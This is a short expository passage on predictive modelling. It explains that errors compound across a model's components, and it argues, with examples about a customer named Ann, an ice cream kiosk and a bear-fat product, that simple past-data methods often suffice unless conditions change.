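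Errors also compound. If a prediction requires all seven components to be right, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the prediction has only a 48% chance. Real models can tolerate some errors, because a small mistake about Ann's childhood need not change the prediction of what she orders. Still, compounding helps explain why simpler methods often predict better in familiar conditions. A record of what Ann ordered last summer already reflects her drives, upbringing and beliefs, so nobody has to measure them separately.

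It therefore makes sense for a model to include only the components that bear on what has changed since the data were collected. The owner of an ice cream kiosk can predict tomorrow's sales from last week's sales and a weather forecast. If a new law requires health warnings on the cones, the owner should also find out what customers believe about sugar and how much they care about their health. A company that plans to sell bear fat has no sales records, so a larger tasting would be a good place to start.
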